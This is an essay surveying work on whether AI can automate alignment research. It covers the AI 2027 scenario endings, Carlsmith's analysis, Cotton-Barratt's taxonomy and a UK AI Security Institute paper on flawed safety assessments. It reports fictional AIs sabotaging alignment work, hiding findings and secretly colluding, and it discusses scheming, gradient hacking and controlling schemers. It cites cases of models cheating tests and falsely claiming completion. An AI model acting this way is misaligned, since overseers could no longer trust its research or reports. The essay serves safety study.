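The US government makes up for OpenBrain's lost lead by getting it more compute. The government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to close the AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times the share of DeepCent, its Chinese rival. American cyberattacks and the precautions DeepCent takes against them slow DeepCent by about 25 percent, and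 later by 40 percent. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150.

DeepCent has no such help. It knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same fault, but slowing down would put it further behind. It needs an alignment method that works quickly and barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts in both countries say they have one, and the Chinese leadership, through wishful thinking, orders the company to go ahead. DeepCent adopts a method that everyone involved thinks is right. Its next model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and secretly betrays China in a deal with Safer-4, so even in the hopeful ending, alignment fails at one of the two leading projects.

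### What differs between the endings

The two endings of AI 2027 start from the same situation, but they differ in much more than how fast alignment research moves relative to capabilities research. Comparing them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a company giving alignment research time to catch up.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| System doing the research | Agent-4, then Agent-5 | Older models, then Safer-1 to Safer-4 |
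| How the system reasons | In a form people cannot read | In English, for Safer-1 and Safer-2 |
| Progress multiplier after the vote | Keeps rising | Falls to 20, then reaches 200 by February 2028 |
| OpenBrain's alignment experts | About ten | Five times as many, later hundreds |
| Agent-4's interpretability findings | Agent-4 keeps them secret | People uncover them |
| OpenBrain's share of world AI compute | 20 percent before the vote, no increase described | 50 percent |
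| American competitors | No forced merger | Government closes five projects and merges them into OpenBrain |
| Position against DeepCent | Lead grows from two months to three | Lead disappears, then slowly returns |
| Control of the project | Original Oversight Committee | Reorganised committee whose members can see all use of the AI systems |
| Arrival of superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |

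So many things change at once that nobody can tell from the story whether more time, more experts or more compute alone would have been enough. The switch to readable reasoning probably helps the most, since it lets people see whether an alignment method has worked. But OpenBrain can switch without losing its lead only because the government then takes over its competitors' chips.

How the endings were written is another reason for caution. The authors wrote the race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible. They then went back to the branching point and, after several attempts, wrote what they thought would most likely leave people in control. Because they chose the changes with a good outcome in mind, the comparison is evidence of what they think success would require, but it cannot confirm that they are right.

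The story also never gives the share of compute that OpenBrain devotes to alignment research, which would be the most useful number here. In June 2027 the company uses 6 percent of its compute to run copies of Agent-3 and 25 percent for experiments, but the story doesn't divide either figure between capabilities and alignment. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's co-authors, projects that the leading company will use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run its AI researchers, 20 percent to produce training data and 35 percent for experiments. That breakdown doesn't list alignment separately either.

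In an appendix on the slowdown ending, *AI 2027* lists techniques that OpenBrain might use to train Safer-2. One is to spend more of the compute budget on alignment training, "e.g. 40% instead of 1%". This comes close to supplying the missing number, but alignment training applies known methods to a model, while alignment research looks for better methods. A fortyfold increase would still be a larger change than most of those in the table, though *AI 2027* mentions it only as an example. It would also be hard to justify to leaders who had so far been unwilling to give up performance for safety.

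### Criticism and replies

The scenario's dates have attracted the most public criticism. After one of its creators pushed the forecast back, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that people had been building their world around a fantasy. He had earlier dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction. In November 2025 the authors added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. The group has since shortened its forecasts again.

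Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, had expected this kind of reaction. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written soon after the scenario came out, he pointed out that a story made of the most plausible next steps leaves out wars, new laws and other surprises. He argued that more of these would delay AI than speed it up, so the story was bound to look too fast in hindsight. He thought a more realistic middle estimate was around 2030 or 2031.

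When superintelligence is built affects whether alignment keeps pace, because a later date gives researchers more time to prepare. Harms recalled Kokotajlo saying that he was much less pessimistic about superintelligence built after 2030. But the problem with Agent-4 could arise in any year if a company let AI systems do alignment research that nobody else could check.

Harms agreed with much of the scenario but considered the race ending the only realistic one. He wrote that the slowdown ending "contains a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He accepted that the AI 2027 team had not meant it to be realistic, but suspected that it was even less realistic than they believed. He wanted readers to treat it as an exercise in hope.

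*AI 2027* concedes much of this. It says that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment and relies partly on luck, and it presents the ending as a best guess at how people might muddle through, not as a plan to aim for. By July 2026 the same group was recommending a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But *AI 2027* also says that many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. From private conversations, the group believes that most staff at leading companies do not expect to need a slowdown at all. If Harms is right about the miracles, his criticism applies to those companies as well.

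Some of Harms's other disagreements also bear on the slowdown ending, because they concern OpenBrain's lead. He doubted that any one company would be months ahead of the rest, since researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish their results, and spies steal the rest. In the scenario he considered most likely, the Chinese project could be level with the American companies or even ahead of them by August 2027. An American company would then have no lead to give up in a slowdown. AI 2027 predicts that gaps will widen once the best models speed up their owners' research, which is possible but depends on the leader keeping its methods secret.

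Harms also expected people to take the warnings less seriously than they do in the story. He thought many would dismiss the leaked memo as exaggeration, particularly after OpenBrain's press office replied. The 6–4 vote to slow down follows a massive public backlash, so a calmer public would make that outcome less likely.

Harms was more optimistic about slowing down than some safety researchers in one respect. In response to arguments like Bowman's for staying near the capability frontier, he said that researchers could already do useful alignment and interpretability work on existing models, so they no longer needed to rush ahead to see what the problems would look like. If so, a pause would slow alignment research less than capabilities research, which would improve the relative rate. His view fits the research on Safer-1 fairly well, since OpenBrain learns most from a model weaker than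 the one it has just given up.

A 2025 LessWrong post, *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, doubts that a model could both reason in readable text and be a superhuman AI researcher, as the strategy requires of Safer-1. The best models of the time could complete software tasks that took people about two hours. Extrapolating from their results, the post estimates that a superhuman coder that reasons in readable text might need around 5,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, far more than seemed to be available. If so, the first superhuman coder would need a different design, perhaps one whose reasoning people could not read, and OpenBrain would have to invent a readable alternative before it could build Safer-1.

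Progress did not level off as that forecast predicted, and by late 2026 AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The objection is still useful because it identifies what the slowdown depends on. AI 2027 assumes that readable reasoning cuts the multiplier from 70 to 20, and that OpenBrain recovers the difference within about three months. If readable models were much weaker than that, or took a year to catch up, OpenBrain would need a far longer lead than the two months it had.

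## Joe Carlsmith's analysis of why alignment research may be harder to automate

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on people being able to read a model's reasoning and so tell whether an alignment method has worked. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, published in April 2025, the same month as the scenario, examined how people could judge alignment research done by AI systems, and what would happen if they couldn't. He thought that safe automation had a real chance of success, but that some alignment research is harder to check than most capabilities research.

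### The goal

Carlsmith borrows Leike's idea of a minimal viable product (MVP) and defines an "alignment MVP" as AI labour that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

Carlsmith argues for aiming at an alignment MVP first because an aligned superintelligence would itself count as one, so an MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also build an MVP and finish faster with its help. They might manage to build an MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence unaided. Carlsmith used to ask how hard the problem would be for humans alone, but now considers that the wrong question.

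Critics sometimes mock automating alignment research as getting AI to do "our homework", a phrase Bowman uses for his second chapter. Carlsmith replies that people rarely make the same complaint about automating capabilities research. Most forecasters assume that automated researchers, not people, would build superintelligence.

An alignment MVP does not require a handoff, by which Carlsmith means that humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. People could review the work while the AI systems carried on, and step in only when they found a problem. One commenter on the essay argued that if people remain a necessary part of the process, a company can't very quickly turn a lot of compute into a lot of alignment research. Carlsmith replied that readers could assume an MVP ready for handoff without changing much in his analysis. The objection still matters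 for how fast alignment research moves relative to capabilities research, because reviewers who fell as far behind as people do with Agent-3 would find problems only after the AI systems had built a lot of further work on them.

### How the plan could fail

A company might build an alignment MVP and still fail to align a superintelligence. Perhaps no amount of research at the level of top human experts would be enough. Even if such research could succeed, the company might have too little time or give the work too few chips and staff.

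The company might also fail to get an MVP because its AI systems are not capable enough, though Carlsmith expects that to be temporary. He thinks a system able to take control from humanity could probably do top-level alignment research too, since it would eventually have to align its own successors, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. A reader objected that a million fast-thinking AI systems with Stalin's abilities would probably find it easier to seize power than to do alignment research. Carlsmith conceded that AI systems might at some level of ability be able to seize power but not do alignment research, though he said this was not the case he was most concerned with.

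Most of the essay is about why people might fail to get alignment research from AI systems capable of doing it. The systems may be scheming. Training data may be scarce, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Staff may not put in the tedious work of building tools and fixing problems that automating a particular job requires. These shortages of data and effort worry Carlsmith more directly than sabotage does, and he has no clever answer to them. Companies would have to invest enough and hold back capabilities long enough to benefit from that investment.

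The remaining cause of failure, which Carlsmith analyses most closely, is that people can't evaluate the research. Developers use evaluations of an AI system's work both to train it and to check whether a change has helped. If the evaluations are poor, the system may learn to flatter the evaluator's biases (sycophancy) or to cheat (reward hacking). The evaluator may also not know how to interpret the result. All of this can happen even if the system has no hidden goals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* builds on this point to argue that undetected errors could make a whole safety assessment misleading.

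### Judging the output and judging the process

An evaluator can examine an output or the process that produced it. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by reading it and checking its claims. Someone who knows no string theory can still judge the process by looking at the authors' reputation and whether other physicists reviewed the book.

Most real judgements mix the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because the detective doubts the suspect could invent it. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would be very weak evidence.

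Leike's critics on LessWrong relied on the same distinction when they trusted that human authors' mistakes were mostly honest. People have less evidence that an AI system has good intentions, so they have to check its output more thoroughly. Human experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standard an automated researcher would have to meet.

Scalable oversight can help evaluators check outputs. AI systems could split a paper into parts and check each one, or argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. A company could also have large teams of AI systems carry out very expensive evaluations, then train a cheaper evaluator to imitate them. Nobody knows how much these methods will help. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online crowdworkers could assess new research in string theory, even if the task were broken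 into pieces and AI systems debated the main points. Human physicists might similarly struggle to assess superhuman research. But evaluators of an alignment MVP only have to recognise work at the level of the best human experts, which he considers substantially easier.

People have to predict how a system will behave on tasks whose output they can't judge. Suppose they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not at level three. They can train a system on level one and test it on level two, and a good result is some evidence that it will do well on level three. Interpretability offers another kind of evidence. If researchers could see that a system was trying its hardest to produce good research, they would have a reason to trust work they couldn't follow.

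A scheming system could spoil the physics test by behaving well wherever people can check. One reader pointed out that a system that isn't scheming could also pass the test and then fail, if it had learned, like Agent-3, to produce work that only looks good. The failure would appear at level three, where nobody could see it. People couldn't detect it from test scores alone, so much would depend on whether they could detect it with interpretability.

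### Three kinds of research

People can check outputs better in some fields than in others. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how it can be evaluated.

The easiest research to evaluate is what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research, where everyone can see whether a clear measure has improved. Capabilities researchers have many such measures, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Alignment researchers have some too, including how often a model flatters its users or games its tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents this kind of work, using public benchmarks to measure whether a fix had succeeded.

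In "normal science", such as biology or physics, evaluators ask less clear-cut questions, including whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret its results and what to try next. Scientists still have a fairly good record of reaching agreement, which Carlsmith credits to experiments that can contradict a hypothesis and mathematics that others can check. Researchers find it harder to settle disputes where these are weaker, as in economics.

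Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this category and calls it empirical alignment research. His examples include OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment and tests of whether auditors can discover a model's hidden objective. In some respects alignment researchers are better off than biologists, because they can inspect and alter a model's internal workings and run experiments at the speed of a computer. Their experiments also often need less compute than capabilities experiments, but they would lose that advantage if ordinary training produced scheming models, since they might then have to repeat the most expensive stage of training many times to learn how to prevent scheming.

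Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate because people can't check it with experiments or proofs when they need an answer, and can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where people disagree persistently. Conceptual alignment research includes working out how AI systems might cause harm, criticising methods that nobody can test yet, and combining many kinds of evidence into a safety case.

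Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research depends on how the work can be checked, not on how much insight it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it was not conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Carlsmith was worried about whether people could tell good conceptual research from bad. Doing this research may not be especially hard for AI systems, and in 2025 he already thought the best models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

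A reader objected that normal science depends on conceptual thinking too. The reader had found published figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The reader attributed the difference to one of the experiments measuring something other than what its researchers thought, and expected some well-known alignment experiments to have the same fault.

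Carlsmith replied that people can test an explanation like this once someone suggests it. The reader then raised a harder problem. People can usually confirm a flaw that an AI system points out in a paper, but they have no way to check its report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought capabilities research had the same problem, since a company that asks an AI system for a better model design can't know which better designs the system overlooked. The reader roughly agreed. But a company that misses a flaw in a safety case may release a dangerous model, whereas missing a better design only loses it some efficiency.

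### Using empirical work to automate conceptual work

Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that people can't test. Developers wouldn't need to do much physics to build an AI that does physics, and something similar may hold for alignment. They would still need a safety case for the MVP. That would take some conceptual work, but perhaps little enough for people to do mostly by themselves.

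This suggests that a company would first automate empirical alignment research, which people can check fairly well, and then have its automated researchers run huge numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating conceptual research.

Many of Carlsmith's proposed experiments use questions whose answers the researchers already know. They could assign one AI system to argue for the true answer and another to argue for a false one, and see whether an uninformed judge picks the true one. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and ask physicists from other specialties to reproduce those results with the model's help. For philosophy, they could plant subtle mistakes in arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people notice them. They could also test forecasting by asking a model trained only on data up to a certain date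 to predict later events.

Carlsmith admits such experiments are harder to run in the fields that most resemble conceptual alignment research, where people seldom agree on the answers. He draws some hope from analytic philosophy, where specialists agree reasonably well on which objections are strong even when they disagree about the conclusion. Automated researchers could also study models' behavior and internals in great detail.

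One reader asked how a better understanding of models would help anyone decide whether an untestable idea was a good contribution to alignment. It might give people grounds to trust the AI system's opinion of the idea, much as a layperson trusts a textbook because of who wrote it, but they still could not check the idea itself. For the hardest conceptual questions, Carlsmith's plan probably relies on judging the process that produced an answer, which is the kind of evidence a scheming system could most easily corrupt.

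### The comparison with capabilities research

Evaluation difficulties slow alignment research relative to capabilities research only if they affect alignment research more. Carlsmith begins with reasons to think they might not. Capabilities researchers also need judgement to interpret results and choose experiments. Models game the coding tasks that capabilities research depends on, and an AI system that flattered its developers' ideas about how to build advanced AI could lead them into an expensive failure. Biologists and business strategists face similar problems. Since companies want AI systems that can find cancer treatments, they have a commercial reason to develop better evaluation methods, which alignment researchers could borrow.

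He also explains why this is only partly reassuring. A capabilities team misled by its AI systems may lose a training run and try again, but there may be no second attempt if a safety case has a critical flaw. The methods might also arrive too late, because companies may prefer to automate AI research first and leave biology until much of the rapid progress is over. By then they could be using far more powerful systems, which would be more likely to scheme. Even good methods from biology would not cover conceptual alignment research, which has no equivalent of laboratory experiments.

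*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, explains the difference in stakes through a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is a direct test but may kill them, while a test in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in the body. Developers who want AI systems to make money can move from safe to direct feedback in small steps. They can have a system trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally try to raise the value of a company. In capabilities research, too, an idea that is hard to judge at first eventually shows up in benchmark scores.

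Alignment researchers can't release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the mistake. It is doubtful that safe substitutes, such as rewarding research that looks good to human reviewers, would work. According to the note, automated alignment research can keep up with capabilities research only if researchers find tasks whose results are both reasonably safe to observe and close to what they care about. Whether such tasks exist depends partly on how much the lessons from today's models apply to superhuman ones, and partly on whether capabilities grow smoothly. Small steps would let researchers test a method on each model before relying on it for the next.

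Commercial demand may do less than Carlsmith hopes to produce the evaluation methods that alignment research needs. A reader described an owner who gives an AI system $100,000, waits until the owner can withdraw a billion dollars, waits another year to see whether anyone finds evidence of fraud, and then presses a button that rewards the system. Such an owner doesn't need to be good at judging business plans, and companies that worked this way could automate much of the economy without inventing those evaluation methods. Carlsmith had argued in the essay that rewards this distant provide too little data and take too long to train on. The reader answered that people went to the Moon without first training on Moon landings. The disagreement is about whether AI systems can learn to pursue long projects without practising on many of them. If they can, developers will feel less pressure to solve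 the evaluation problem.

Another reader feared that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate, because it could always be tested objectively by revenue and, later, by the output of chips and electricity. If so, no amount of work on automating alignment research would close the gap. Carlsmith thought this very possible and agreed that laws and norms to restrain capabilities research would probably be important.

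*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to quantify the comparison by rating five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. Each area is rated from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher number means that AI can speed up the area more easily. The ratings combine the forecaster's judgement with that of several AI models. The averages for the two groups are as follows.

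| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
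| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Capabilities research scores higher overall, and the forecaster expects most areas of it to become ten times as fast before safety research does. The two most heavily weighted factors almost cancel out, because capabilities research has much better feedback but safety research depends less on compute, so extra AI labour helps it more. Most of the overall gap therefore comes from the lower-weighted factors. Scores also vary widely within each group. Alignment theory has the lowest score of all, at 4.0, but tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.9, above the 5.4 for better pre-training algorithms. The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and asked readers to take it lightly, which seems right because the result depends so much on the choice of weights.

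A commenter on the forecast thought it underrated a problem that capabilities researchers will face. Once AI systems can reliably do tasks that take a week, the obvious test of whether a new system is better also takes a week or more. Capabilities researchers would need a quicker substitute, and could then end up optimising something other than what they wanted. Many alignment researchers could still work with tasks lasting minutes or hours. The commenter accepted that this would not slow work on making models cheaper to train and run, because those researchers don't have to measure any new ability.

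### What scheming would change

Most of these comparisons assume that AI systems try equally hard at alignment and capabilities research. A scheming system could do capabilities research well and alignment research badly, as Agent-4 does. Reviewers would then have to catch flaws designed to escape them, and even perfect reviewers could not detect good ideas that the system withheld. Carlsmith gives the example of Einstein, who could have withheld his best work from other physicists. It would have been harder for him to convince them of a false theory if they were watching for deception, because they could test it with experiments and mathematics.

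Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming. He found it plausible that the first systems able to do top-level alignment research wouldn't scheme either, particularly if they arrived soon and resembled those models. If they did scheme, researchers might be able to detect it and train it away.

As a last resort, people could try to get useful research from systems they believed were scheming, while preventing them from escaping or manipulating anyone. Carlsmith calls this quite scary and would want it to be temporary, lasting until people learned enough to rule out scheming in later systems. They couldn't rely on judging the process that produced the research, so they would have to rely on checking the output. He is therefore more hopeful about getting empirical research from schemers than about getting conceptual research. A company with scheming systems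 could end up with fast empirical work but almost no conceptual work it could trust.

### Cotton-Barratt's three types of alignment work

In November 2026, the research organisation Forethought published *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), which divides the field differently, into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Cotton-Barratt thinks people should track the three separately because they differ in what it takes to automate them and in how much harm a subtly misaligned AI system could do while carrying them out.

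Empirical research here means designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to aim for. For example, an AI agent might study how two properties of a model are related, or look for the training method that most improves an alignment score. Automating this work takes largely the same abilities as automating capabilities research, so Cotton-Barratt expects that automation to arrive without special effort.

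Cotton-Barratt counts choosing what to measure as conceptual research, although the same researchers often do both conceptual and empirical work, and designing the measure is often the hardest part. This makes empirical alignment research look easier to automate than in Carlsmith's account, but only because someone else has to supply the measure. Conceptual research is harder to automate because researchers have no reliable sign of progress to train AI systems on. Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting examples of good conceptual work as training data, building software that helps existing models reason better about conceptual questions, and designing benchmarks for conceptual ability. Automated capabilities researchers could then work on raising the benchmark scores.

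Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt compares it to engineering, and empirical research to science. AI systems already do some of this work when they grade another model's behaviour during training. They could also inspect training data for material that might teach bad habits, or monitor a model while it learns. Automating more of it would require AI systems with good judgement about the details, and ways to use their labour in training. In the most ambitious version, a model that already cared about being aligned would reflect on each change to itself instead of being pushed blindly towards a training target. This could apply the model's full intelligence to the problem, but it would be risky because developers would struggle to confirm that the model was aligned enough to begin with.

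Progress on one type of research can't always make up for slow progress on another. Developers might be better at building aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. Cotton-Barratt points out that using automated experiments to raise the best available score could then produce a worse system than following the developers' best guess about training. Direct work might make a model entirely safe, but without better conceptual research developers would struggle to be confident of that, and the same methods could fail on the next model. Good automated conceptual research would come close to solving the whole problem, in his view, because it could prepare for automating the other types and show how far to trust them.

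### Why a single speed-up figure can mislead

If a company reports a single speed-up for "alignment research", readers can't see these differences. Suppose, again for illustration, that the next model needs 12 months of alignment work at the old human pace, and that the three types of work are done one after another.

| Type of work | Months at the human pace | Multiplier | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
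| Empirical research | 6 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Direct alignment work | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Conceptual research | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | 12 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

Alignment research can fall behind capabilities research even when its average multiplier is higher. Weighted by each type's share of the work, the three alignment multipliers average about 13. If capabilities research had a multiplier of 10, the 12 months of capabilities work from the earlier example would take 1.2 months and the alignment work 2.6, so the company would have to wait 1.4 months. Doubling the speed of conceptual research would save a month, while doubling the speed of empirical research would save less than a week.

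The correct overall multiplier of 4.6 would soon be out of date, because it depends on the mix of work. If the next model needed twice as much conceptual research and the same amount of everything else, the multiplier would fall to about 3.3, even if the AI systems were no worse. The figure also assumes that the empirical research aims at the right measure. If it doesn't, doing that research 20 times faster gets researchers to the wrong target sooner.

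According to a footnote in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, speed matters less than whether people have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time AI systems reach it.

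## The UK AI Security Institute's argument that automated safety assessments can mislead

If developers need to solve alignment for each new system in time, someone has to judge whether they have succeeded. In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this judgement could go badly wrong once AI agents do most of the research behind it. They assume that the agents are not scheming, which rules out sabotage like Agent-4's in *AI 2027*. Even then, they argue, a company could end up with a large body of convincing research and a catastrophically wrong estimate of how safe its next model is.

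### From one agent to the next

Bowkis and colleagues treat AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the one before. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next agent is not scheming:

overall safety assessment = P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

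The assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. It should be calibrated, meaning that if a company judged many agents 99 percent likely not to scheme, about 99 in 100 of them would turn out not to. If the assessment shows a low risk, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to study Agent N+2.

At first, people make most of the difficult judgements, including which alignment scores to improve and what the results mean. Agents write code, build test environments and try to improve those scores. Later, agents propose their own lines of research, invent their own measures and write the assessments. Human researchers then review the agents' work much as a funding body reviews the research it funds.

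The plan starts with an Agent 0 that does not scheme, and it needs each step in capability to be small enough for one agent to study the next. Each assessment must cover the next agent's motives and also estimate whether people will be able to judge that agent's research on its own successor well enough.

Sabotage by a scheming agent would break this chain. The researchers might also find no way to align Agent N+1, but they would then know they had failed and could stop. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and examine the case in which the company wrongly believes it has aligned Agent N+1.

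### What makes a task hard to supervise

The institute's argument builds on Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. In a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, people can check the answer and experts agree on what counts as correct. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, although people can judge some of them easily. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write an exact rule for recognising one.

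A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

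Physicists could correct this mistake by continuing to test their ideas. Alignment researchers can't safely test a superintelligence this way, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. Someone then has to decide what this evidence implies about a more capable system in situations where it could do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the most important hard-to-supervise tasks, along with deciding which lines of research deserve more resources.

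Hard-to-supervise tasks overlap with what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, but they also occur within ordinary experiments. An agent that tries to provoke another model into misbehaving has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a suitable test and interpret the response. Each of these choices affects how useful the result is, even though the job as a whole may look easy to supervise.

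The tasks also get harder as agents improve. More capable agents can design experiments that are harder for people to follow, and the systems they study can misbehave in more ways. A sufficiently advanced model might manipulate its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking.

### Why people may miss agents' errors

People make mistakes in alignment research too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Leike's critics raised a similar objection on LessWrong.

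Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think of. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. A reviewer who noticed the name could easily change it. But language models can recognise the author of a text from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways that a reviewer would not think to check.

Some sound methods for aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. The arguments might use unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that an agent has drawn from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers could not identify an error in such an argument even if they had plenty of time. They may also have little time, because agents can produce research much faster than people can review it.

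An error can also spread from one study to many others. People still supply most of the measures that agents try to improve, such as the share of the performance gap recovered in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment. But if an agent invents a measure with a subtle flaw, every study that uses it will have the same flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues cite tests of models from April 2026 as early evidence. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29 percent of samples that it had completed such a task. These figures show that agents may fake success when a task is too hard. But the developers could count only the cases they detected, so the figures are weaker evidence about errors that nobody detects. Bowkis and colleagues say only that agents' research might contain more errors than comparable human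 research after people have reviewed both.

### Combining results into one probability

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper it uses is correct within its stated uncertainty. Suppose Agent N writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Together they are strong evidence if they are independent, but they might all rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave somewhat like people. If that theory is wrong, all ten could fail together.

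For example, a company might have three arguments that its next model is safe, any one of which would be enough if it were sound. Each has a 0.1 probability of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If their errors are fully shared, the probability is 0.1, a hundred times higher. If their errors are partly shared, the probability is between these two values.

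| How the errors are related | Probability that all three arguments are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001 |
| Any two look independent, but when two fail the third always fails too | 0.01 |
| All three rely on an assumption that has a 0.05 probability of being false | About 0.05 |
| Fully shared | 0.1 |

In the second case, a reviewer who compared the arguments two at a time would find nothing wrong but still underestimate the risk tenfold. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on each other in this way even when no two are correlated. These relationships can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns gradient hacking, every paper that relies on it being unable to do so fails at once.

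Papers can share errors because the same agent, or copies of it, did all the research, because human reviewers have the same biases, or because the papers use the same methods. Some of these links are obvious, but an assessor also has to allow for those nobody has noticed, which makes combining the evidence another hard-to-supervise task.

An agent could select a few key papers to leave less to combine, but people would then have to trust its selection. Safety engineers have proposed using a diagram called a Bayesian belief network to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method that uses language models, groups evidence from a common source before combining it. Both approaches can correct for a shared source once it is identified, but they offer less protection against an assumption that everyone takes for granted.

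Language models also have trouble keeping related probabilities consistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models to forecast events based on stock returns, then calculated how much a bettor was certain to win by exploiting contradictions between the forecasts. The forecasts were less consistent when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details could make the problem ten times worse. An agent writing an overall safety assessment would have to combine far more complicated evidence.

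### How similar AI systems' errors are

A company might try to avoid shared errors by having one AI system check another's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how independent such a check would be, using data on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

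Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. This is a direct problem for a company that uses AI models to catch mistakes in other models' research.

Using very different models seems to help somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions. They estimated how different two models were by measuring how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their writing. After allowing for chance, the most different pairs shared errors about half as strongly as the most similar pairs, but they still shared more errors than chance would explain.

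In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a stronger correlation in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and two forecasters who always answered 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o.

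These studies used questions with known answers, so their figures may not apply to alignment research. But in the institute's model, copies of a single agent do much of the work, and they would probably share more errors than models from competing companies do.

### Generalization and scalable oversight

Developers can't solve the problem just by collecting more human feedback, because people approve of the wrong answers too. Bowkis and colleagues think carefully chosen judges, better tools for reviewers and structured discussion among experts would help, but probably not enough. They consider two other ways of training agents for hard-to-supervise tasks more promising.

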